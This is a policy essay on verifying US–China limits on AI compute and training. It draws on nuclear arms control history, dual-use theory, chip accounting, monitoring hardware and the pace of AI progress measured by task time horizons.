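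For closer monitoring, they favour a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the reported work. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But they say most of the methods in their report still need years of research, and they call the shared, trusted computers needed to repeat samples of work "a tall order."

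Harack and colleagues test their proposals against the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can train models across many sites with almost no loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. In their main design, each data centre would have simple monitoring hardware, and both sides would verify one additional data centre that could check the results without revealing private information.

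They conclude that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years. Unlike data centres, these weapons move around, and their owners have strong reasons to keep the designs secret.

These estimates are compatible, since testing a new device takes less time than installing it across two countries and persuading each side to trust the results. But they are not fully independent, because Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the paper by Baker and colleagues. This makes it less surprising that all three find verification feasible with enough preparation.

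Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has run a small pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined, using Confidential Computing to carry out confidential safety tests. The pilot is evidence that one party can test another's model without taking a copy of it. But Anthropic took part willingly, and the pilot did not show that inspectors could find a hidden training run or withstand a hostile government's attempts to fool them. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have also built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, so manufacturers in both the United States and China have some experience with it.

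### Hidden and smuggled chips

All of these designs require the verifier to know where the chips are. Because only a few companies and plants can make advanced chips, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors record each chip when it is made and track it from then on, rather than search for secret data centres. This works best for future chips. For chips already in use, inspectors would have to rely on owners' reports, sales records and intelligence.

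The lower the threshold for training compute, the fewer chips inspectors can miss. In a country with a million H100-class chips, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would need 1,000 of them for about a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the country's chips to rule it out. A run of 10^22 FLOP would need only ten chips for the same period, and no national count could be that exact. But a run of about 3×10^26 FLOP would need 100,000 chips for 90 days, so a government would have to hide a tenth of the country's chips and a very large supply of electricity.

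Smuggling makes chips harder to count, and American export controls both help and hinder the count. Scher and Thiergart argue that controls help by keeping advanced chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that must join an agreement. But a Chinese company that had obtained banned chips would have a good reason not to report them, so negotiators might have to promise owners immunity for chips they acquired before the agreement. China also makes its own AI chips, so following the supply chain would require inspecting Chinese factories as well as those of America's partners.

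Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq, where they concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. A chip agreement would probably need to give inspectors the right to visit suspicious sites, like the wider access that the IAEA sought afterwards. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could provide leads, but a training run on 1,000 chips would involve far fewer people than a national weapons programme, so fewer might reveal it.

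### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also divide a large training run among many small data centres. If inspectors ignored sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, a developer could link ten sites with 500 chips each. At the speed assumed above, the 5,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days if they worked as fast as chips at a single site. Sending updates over the slower connections between sites would make the run take longer, but Scher and Thiergart expect methods for this kind of training to keep improving. They therefore think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

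Baker and colleagues deal with part of the problem by defining chips under one owner's control as a single cluster, even when they are in different places, so ten linked sites would have to be declared together. This counting rule is sensible, but the verifier still has to discover that the sites are working together. Network taps could reveal this at sites the inspectors know about, and limits on outside connections could prevent it there.

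A training run spread over many sites needs as many chips as one at a single site, but it makes large buildings a less reliable sign of what a country is doing and gives inspectors more places to cover. A treaty that limited only giant data centres would be easy to evade if training across many sites became efficient. Counting chips would still work, though it would cost more and intrude on more businesses.

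### Computing spent when a model is used

An AI system's ability depends only partly on its training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often perform better when they use more computing for each question. A developer could keep a training run below the legal limit and make up some of the difference this way. A treaty that counted only training compute would leave this extra computing out of the total.

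Long reasoning by many copies of a model would still occupy a large number of chips, which inspectors could count in the same way as chips used for training. Baker and colleagues argue that the methods for verifying training can also cover large-scale use of a model. But a model may not give exactly the same answer when the verifier repeats a job, so the verifier must be able to distinguish ordinary variation from a false report.

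Limits on communication between groups of chips would not help here, because they are designed to let each group answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, where inspectors could watch how the owner used the model. This would work only as long as no copy of the weights existed elsewhere.

Small-scale use is the hardest to monitor. Baker and colleagues admit that a powerful model may not need thousands of chips to be dangerous. They think network taps and features inside chips might allow governments to monitor small-scale use of the most capable models, but power measurements and staff interviews probably would not. Many military systems may also be small enough to run on ordinary amounts of hardware. Governments can learn little about such systems by counting chips, just as they learned nothing about short-range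 missiles by counting long-range ones.

### How good a unit chips would make

Chips could serve as a countable unit for AI arms control. They are physical objects that only a few suppliers can make, and a developer needs large numbers of them to train the most capable models. Counting them would be no more arbitrary than counting a bomber as one warhead when it could carry 20. As with nuclear weapons, negotiators could agree on a counting rule and improve it later.

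Chip counts are nevertheless a poor measure of many things governments might want to limit. They work best for projects that use tens of thousands of chips or more, where a cheat would have to hide a great deal of hardware. They quickly become less useful at lower thresholds, where ordinary measurement errors and a few smuggled chips can hide a violation. They are practically useless for limiting a finished model that runs on a handful of chips. Any limit set in chips would also need regular adjustment, since better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same amount of computing.

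Chips are harder to monitor from space than missile silos. For SALT I, each superpower could count the other's silos by satellite, and they accepted inspectors at their missile sites only 15 years later. Harack and colleagues find that governments can learn the broad outline of a rival's computing and power projects on their own, but cannot reliably tell what the computers are doing. An AI agreement that relied on satellites could therefore cover little more than the construction of very large data centres. To limit chips or training runs, the United States and China would have to accept inspections or monitoring devices from the start.

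## Dual use: telling permitted activity from prohibited activity

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without learning what the chips are used for. The same data centre may be used to train a chatbot, forecast the weather and sort satellite pictures for an army. If an agreement prohibited only some of this work, inspectors would have to look more closely, and they would then learn things unrelated to the agreement.

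Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use. Dual use therefore does not always prevent an agreement, though critics of AI arms control often treat it as decisive. Whether it prevents one depends on how much inspectors need to see and how much harm they could do with what they learn.

### Enough access to catch a cheat, but not to help an enemy

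In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states pass up agreements that would save them money on weapons because inspectors checking for violations might also find out how to attack a base or where the army is weak. They call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side in, and enough inspectors with free access would find almost any violation.

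Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, while the other watches it and can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. The watching state offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state will keep its promise if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. The cheat also loses its reward if it succeeds, because it will reveal its new weapons to bargain with them.

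If S is 20, G is 100, k is 2 and λ is 10 per cent, the watching state needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If the country has a large civilian industry that it can quickly convert, so that λ doubles to 20 per cent with everything else unchanged, the watching state needs about an 88 per cent chance of detection.

Besides this minimum level of access, there is a maximum, above which the watching state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If the maximum in this example corresponded to a 60 per cent chance of detection, the first country could accept any level of access that gave a 33 to 60 per cent chance, but the second would have no acceptable level.

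If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by signing. High stakes make an agreement harder to verify, but in this model they do not prevent one by themselves.

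The result applies less well to AI, because the model treats arming only as an expense. A company that trains a prohibited AI model might also earn money from it, which amounts to a negative k. In the first example, changing k from 2 to −2 raises the required chance of detection from 33 to 56 per cent. Restraint would also save the two states less money, so they would have less to share as a reward for compliance.

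In the basic version of the model, only one side can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both can. The version where both can arm is closer to the position of the United States and China.

### Iraq, Britain and the INF Treaty

Iraq after the Gulf War shows that a state can look guilty when it refuses inspections for reasons other than hiding banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam.

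When Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. A thorough search would have shown Washington whether Iraq was complying, but also how to target Saddam. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between proving compliance and exposing the regime to attack, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is a strong claim because the war had several causes, but the pattern of obstruction fits their account well.

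Between the world wars, factories that built civilian aircraft could quickly switch to building bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared Britain's forces were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government worried that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

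The trade-off eased during the negotiations that led to the INF Treaty. The United States at first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realized that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have studied American stealth technology and radar. From 1986 they asked for permanent access to only one Soviet missile plant, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.

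The Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' objections protected incompetence more than military strength. Better procedures and a new political judgement had made both sides' missiles easier to inspect, although the missiles themselves had not changed. This suggests that a severe trade-off need not be permanent.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ in period, weapons and governments. The arms races involved account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause that spending. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that the espionage problem matters only once both sides are open to an agreement in principle.

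### Two ways in which a technology can be dual-use

Vaynman and Volpe divide dual use into two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Inspectors need more access when it is low. Integration is how widely a country uses the technology in its armed forces and civilian economy. When integration is high, the same access reveals more secrets, so the country will accept less of it.

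They judge distinguishability by whether the military and civilian versions look different, are made differently and are deployed differently, and by how quickly one can become the other. They judge integration by how many tasks the technology performs and how cheaply users can adopt it.

Nuclear reactors and delivery vans both have military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones. But a reactor does a few specialised jobs, usually at its own site, whereas motor vehicles are everywhere, so inspectors checking an army's vehicles would see much of the army.

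The two properties produce four combinations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970. Few obstacles. (2 cases) | Warships, aircraft, artillery. States use their own intelligence or tightly limited inspections. (16 cases) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology. Inspections may be intrusive but cover a narrow range of activities. (6 cases) | Cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. The "dead zone". (5 cases) |

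In the dead zone, inspectors need extensive access, but the host can safely give them very little. Vaynman and Volpe expect verified agreements to fail there even when both sides would gain from restraint.

### What they found in 24 technologies

To test this, they listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the Industrial Revolution, and checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. This gave 24 technologies. They rated each one high or low on both properties and split those that had changed over time, which produced 29 cases. They then examined what states had negotiated and, where records survived, whether problems of detection or disclosure had influenced the result.

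The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964, the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in underground silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and SALT followed.

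Coe and Vaynman attribute that change mostly to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe instead cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that focused on the growing differences between the rockets. Both factors probably helped. The distinction matters for AI because governments can invest in better sensors but may have little influence over whether military and civilian AI come to look different.

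Space technology moved in the opposite direction. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies could tell scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit without any provision for inspecting satellites. Spacecraft became more versatile in the 1970s, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

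Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could help in principle but would create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. Bad relations alone cannot explain these failures, since the same governments signed SALT II and the INF Treaty in those years.

The rest of the evidence is less conclusive. Some cells of the two-by-two table contain few cases, and the researchers who proposed the theory also rated the technologies. They count the Biological Weapons Convention, the one major agreement in the dead zone, as support for the theory because the convention lacks effective verification. That is reasonable if the theory is about verified agreements, but it also means that states can sign an agreement in the dead zone.

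Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign that a system has a military purpose would probably lie deep in its code, and a state that opened the code to inspectors might expose other weapons or commercial products built on the same algorithms. They suggest that governments restrict behaviour instead of capabilities. Outsiders can observe the effects of an action without inspecting a laboratory, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

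However, AI is not one of the 24 technologies. The study left out components, means of production and technologies that merely improve other weapons. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give semiconductors and high-performance computers the two ratings that define the dead zone, but they exclude both from the test. They explain that states had little to gain from limiting such things, so including them would exaggerate the effect of technology on the absence of agreements. Their forecast about AI therefore extends the theory beyond the cases they used to test it.

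### Autonomous weapons, command systems and training clusters

Vaynman and Volpe also treat AI as a single technology. Their two properties give different answers for different parts of it.

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Many are drones, which were once easy to classify as military or civilian. Until the mid-2000s there were hardly any civilian drones, and a long-range military model such as the American Predator needed its own bases and data links. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in the dead zone from 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence. Cheap civilian models spread, and many now resemble military drones or can quickly be put to military use.

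Autonomy makes it even harder to tell permitted drones from prohibited ones, because two drones with identical hardware may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and the owner can change the software after inspectors leave. States could still count the largest armed drones, which remain distinctive, and limit their number, as with combat aircraft, but this would not show how autonomous the drones were.

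AI models in command systems are harder still, and are the part of AI most likely to belong in the dead zone. An army might use an ordinary commercial language model to summarise intelligence reports or compare plans of attack. The model has no special shape, factory or launch site, and putting it to military use may take only a new set of instructions. To see how officers used it, an inspector would need access to the networks that carry a country's most sensitive information. Inspectors faced a similar problem at Saddam's Special Security Office, where they could not examine the suspected programme without also examining how the president was protected.

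The buildings that house large training clusters are hard to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell a prohibited training run from permitted work. How much an inspection would reveal depends partly on what else the site does. At a data centre that trained only commercial models, inspectors might learn valuable trade secrets but little about the army. A site that also analysed intelligence would be far more sensitive.

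Governments could keep large training runs and secret military work at separate sites. Vaynman and Volpe note that isolated technologies have natural barriers that limit what an inspector can discover about anything else. Separate sites would give AI training some of the same protection, but governments would have less flexibility in how they used expensive chips. The military sites would still need some check on how many chips they held, because otherwise a developer could move a prohibited run there.

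A broadly worded agreement can spare inspectors from having to tell permitted activity from prohibited activity. Coe and Vaynman mention that the major powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military, between the world wars. Inspectors would not have needed to tell tractors from tanks, but every country would have had to give up tractors. Similarly, if a limit on training compute applied to everyone, inspectors would not need to know what a training run was for.

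Koonin, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, explains in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) why such a limit would be hard to sustain. Giving up AI development could mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, so doctors and farmers would oppose it along with software companies. A duty to report large training runs would also apply regardless of their purpose, but it would burden civilians much less than a ban.

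### Why inspectors can work at nuclear plants

Nuclear technology is dual-use too. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and American intelligence reported in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The countries with the most advanced civilian programmes were also the closest to a bomb. Yet most of the world accepts IAEA inspections, which should have failed from the start if dual use made verification impossible.

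They work mainly by accounting for material, which means comparing a plant's records with measurements of what it holds. Between visits, seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved the material. The quantity to watch is the difference between the expected stock and the measured one:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − measured closing stock

If a store begins with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and sends out 15, it should hold 105 kilograms. If the measured amount is 104.6, then 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for.

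The IAEA decides whether such a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The missing 0.4 kilograms of plutonium would be a twentieth of a significant quantity, and might be only a measurement error.

Accounting gets harder as plants get larger. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore cannot rely on measurements alone. A large data centre poses the same problem because a small percentage of unexplained computing can be enough for a prohibited training run.

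A compute threshold could serve as a rough equivalent of the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards, and a verifier could account for chip time instead of kilograms of nuclear material. But four differences make the AI version weaker.

- **Missing material:** Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the stock. A chip used for a prohibited training run is still in its rack the next morning. Inspectors can weigh plutonium again, but they cannot measure last month's computing again and must trust records made at the time.
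- **Copying:** A significant quantity is enough for about one bomb. A single undetected training run could produce a model that its owner can copy indefinitely.
- **A stable threshold:** The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and weapon design. The computing needed for a dangerous model depends on algorithms, which keep improving.
- **The final step:** A country cannot build a bomb without fissile material, so inspectors can concentrate on the plants that produce it. An army can adopt a legally trained model without taking anything that inspectors would miss.

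Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick, needs little space and can look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors might have to visit many military bases. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but, in Coe and Vaynman's account, none to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, and that Iran might not have accepted a perfectly transparent agreement.

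An AI agreement could follow the same approach by monitoring large training runs without restricting military uses. It would limit or reveal how powerful new models are, but it could not keep them out of weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe believe that countries accepted nuclear inspections because the technology was isolated from most other military activity. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no concerns about military secrets outside the nuclear programme. They also recognised that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. China or the United States might want similar reassurance about AI, but inspectors at a frontier data centre could learn about much more than one industry.

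Koonin argues that AI has nothing comparable to the facilities and materials that the IAEA can inspect. Anyone can buy chips, copy models and read the published research, he says, and "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". He also claims that training a 70-billion-parameter model is indistinguishable from running a weather forecast.

Koonin's own example needs more hardware than this suggests. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3×10^24 operations. If each H100-class chip performs 3.5×10^19 operations a day, training would take 180,000 chip-days, or 2,000 chips for three months. Even at two dollars an hour for each chip, renting them would cost more than eight million dollars. A satellite might not reveal what the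 chips were doing, but the company renting them out would know it had a very large customer. His argument is much stronger for smaller models and for copies of models that already exist.

### How monitoring can lead to demands for more monitoring

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines what might happen if the United States and China tried to monitor training despite these problems. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement that requires each country to declare any training run above a certain amount of compute before it begins. These runs are legal only if the developer has declared them and allows monitoring. A joint US-Chinese technical office receives tamper-evident records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories and can request access to a site when something looks wrong.

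The agreement gives each country warning but does not limit what either may build. Both may value that warning if neither expects a small lead to last. Daley concedes that a country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to sign.

Even this modest arrangement could reveal a great deal. Records of chip use might show how quickly a country can bring more computing into service, where its shortages are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its training. Daley thinks that the resulting fear of espionage could set off a cycle:

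1. The inspected country restricts the records it provides.
2. The other country becomes less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the original fear of espionage.

Using better AI to improve monitoring might make an agreement less acceptable. A more capable system can find signs of a hidden training run in limited data, but it can also find secrets in data that seemed harmless. For example, it might combine chip records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a company planned to finish its next model. Governments would have to consider what a rival could learn from stored records several years later, using systems that do not yet exist.

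The third step depends on politics as much as technology. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, who found in her history of nuclear verification that technical evidence alone does not settle what counts as "adequate". In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Scientists could estimate how often an earthquake might resemble an explosion, but each number was a judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

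Opponents of the ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method could work, but the two sides disagreed about how hard it would be to use in secret. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheating country, while supporters stressed the practical problems and the risk of discovery. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon. Some objections will identify real faults, while others will serve mainly to defeat the agreement.

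Each part of this cycle has a historical parallel, but nobody has seen the whole cycle in AI, because no such monitoring exists. Nuclear negotiators found two ways out. In the INF talks, the United States reduced its demands when it realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America. American AI companies and intelligence agencies would have equally strong reasons to resist unlimited inspections of their own data centres. In 1963, negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, and governments did not complete a treaty banning all underground tests until 1996. An AI agreement might also survive by excluding whatever was hardest to inspect, but the excluded activity could then remain outside it for decades.

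### Separating compliance from other information

Daley's main remedy, which he calls "filterability", is that monitoring equipment should reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected country should also be able to check which information the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Designers would specify in advance what each device could reveal, then test how much an opponent could learn by querying it repeatedly or combining the results with other data.

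The sensor at the Soviet missile plant did something similar for a much simpler question. Cryptography offers several possible methods for AI. One is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a data centre could prove that its recorded work stayed below a compute threshold without disclosing the model, the training data or the order of its experiments. Inspectors would still need to know that the records were genuine and covered all the chips.

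A meter that recorded a data centre's power use every second would produce more than 31 million readings a year, from which an analyst might reconstruct much of the site's activity. A device that kept those readings sealed and reported once a month whether the site had stayed below the threshold would give only 12 yes-or-no answers over the same period.

Even then, some information would leak. Under Daley's agreement, a rival would learn from each declaration that a large training run was about to begin, and from a series of declarations how often a country trained new models. A rule for monitoring equipment also cannot stop intelligence agencies from using other sources. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that such methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

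An older solution is to give a neutral organisation full access and allow it to report only whether a country is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that in theory this removes the trade-off entirely. But both sides must believe that the organisation will report violations and that neither of them can infiltrate it. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq is a reason for doubt. Privacy-preserving equipment would leave less for a corrupt inspector to steal, but both sides would still have to trust the people who designed, built and repaired it.

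Daley also wants experts to attack the proposed methods under conditions that both governments have approved. The experts would publish their conclusions but keep the most useful evasion techniques secret. Opponents who wanted more access would then have to point to a weakness shown in testing. He expects this to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it, because governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

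Filtering works best when inspectors need the answer to a narrow question. For example, a machine can use sealed records to check whether chips exceeded the permitted amount of computing. Whether an army lets AI choose its targets is a much broader question, because the answer depends on software, orders and how officers behave under pressure, which no device at a data centre can measure.

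## Speed: whether an agreement can outlast the technology it limits

A compute threshold is of little use once developers can build dangerous models with far less computing, even if a sealed meter can prove that a data centre stayed below it. Rapid progress undermined SALT I both before and after it was signed, and could do the same to an AI agreement. AI may change while diplomats are still negotiating, so that they finish a text about systems nobody uses any more, or after they sign, so that both countries obey a limit that no longer restrains them.

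### Negotiating times and AI progress

SALT I took 30 months to negotiate, SALT II seven years, and START I about nine years, from 1982 to 1991. New START took about a year, partly because its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START I.

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then estimates the length of task at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success, and calls this the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works.

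The chart originally showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the 30 months of SALT I would hold 7.5 doublings:

2^(30/4) = 2^7.5 ≈ 180

If models could handle one-hour tasks when the talks opened, they could handle 180-hour tasks, more than a month of full-time work, by the time the agreement was signed.

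The pace of improvement is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) similarly estimates that its choice of tasks often makes the horizons uncertain by a factor of two either way. For negotiators, an error in the pace matters more. Changing the doubling time by 10 per cent changes the factor of 180 to about 110 or 320, whereas an error of 2.3 in the horizon shifts the date of any milestone by only about five months.

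A doubling is not a fixed amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows, using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models still do worse when a task requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

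Models appear less capable when measured on work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at METR's pace, but Naam argues that the gap is widening because performance improves more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

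Even so, the change is fast by the standards of a treaty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours. They had therefore become better at the longer tasks than they had been at tasks half as long, which suggests at least one doubling in seven months. These are a company's estimates of its own work, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but seven months makes a reasonable slower case:

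| Agreement | Time to negotiate | Doublings, one every 4 months | Doublings, one every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | about 1 year | 3 | 1.7 |
| SALT I | 30 months | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| SALT II | 7 years | 21 | 12 |
| START I | about 9 years | 27 | 15 |

Tests on tasks lasting hours or days cannot support the larger numbers as forecasts. Twenty-seven doublings would multiply the horizon by more than 100 million. But even at the slower pace, the length of task that models can handle would grow about 20-fold during talks that lasted as long as SALT I.

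How much the speed of AI progress matters depends on how the agreement defines what it limits. If negotiators defined dangerous AI by what the best model could do when they started, the definition would be obsolete before they finished. A definition of a data centre or an advanced chip would last longer, because companies use them for years.

Not every negotiation takes years. American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963. The three countries had been discussing test bans since 1958, and they moved quickly once they agreed to leave out underground tests, which had divided them. Negotiators could complete an AI agreement as quickly if they left out the hardest subjects, or if engineers had already done the technical work.

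### Two decades of preparation for the test ban

Scientists did that kind of work for the complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to plan how countries could share earthquake recordings to detect secret underground explosions. Governments were then far from agreeing to a complete ban, but the group designed a monitoring network and ran large international trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. When governments began serious negotiations in 1994, much of the monitoring system already existed as designs or prototypes, and they finished the treaty in under three years.

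Daley takes this as evidence that rivals can test verification together before they agree on anything else. He considers the group an imperfect model for AI, because it needed two decades even though other arms control bodies already existed. He proposes short rounds of testing that governments can revise, beginning with exercises that each country runs separately or that scientists organise unofficially. In each round, experts would measure what a monitoring system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

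The seismologists' early measurements also stayed useful, because shock waves travelled through granite in 1996 just as they had in 1976. Engineers who learn to recognise a training run from its power use may have to start again when developers adopt new chips or training methods, and faster meetings would not prevent that. The results of joint tests would therefore stay useful for longer if the tests concentrated on things that change slowly, such as ways of sealing equipment or confirming how many chips a building holds.

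### Multiple warheads under SALT I

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) can send several warheads to separate targets. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968, more than a year before the SALT talks opened. It began deploying the three-warhead Minuteman III in 1970, during the talks.

The negotiators foresaw the problem. In 1970 each government proposed a ban on MIRVs that the other would not accept. The American version required on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up with the Americans. American satellites also could not have seen whether a factory was making the warheads. SALT I therefore did not limit the number of warheads.

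Both countries then put missiles with several warheads into launchers the agreement allowed. This table uses standard figures for each type at the height of its deployment and the number of warheads that START I later assigned to it:

| Missile | Launchers | Warheads per missile | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Minuteman III, on land | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| American Poseidon, in submarines | 496 | 10 | 4,960 |
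| Soviet SS-17, on land | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| Soviet SS-18, on land | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| Soviet SS-19, on land | 360 | 6 | 2,160 |

The 1,046 American launchers could hit 6,610 separate targets, and the 818 Soviet ones could hit 5,840. SALT I's limits on launchers held because neither side needed more of them, but they did little to limit the damage each side could do.

SALT II would have capped launchers for missiles with multiple warheads at 1,200 on each side, with no more than 820 of them on land. It would also have stopped either side from adding warheads to existing types of land-based missile. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Neither treaty took effect. The first binding limit on warheads was START I's, which entered into force 22 years after the two sides signed SALT I.

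Speed was therefore only part of the reason for the failure. The negotiators knew about MIRVs but could not agree on how to verify a ban, and the United States did not want to give up its lead. That lead was short, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s on larger missiles, which could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs.

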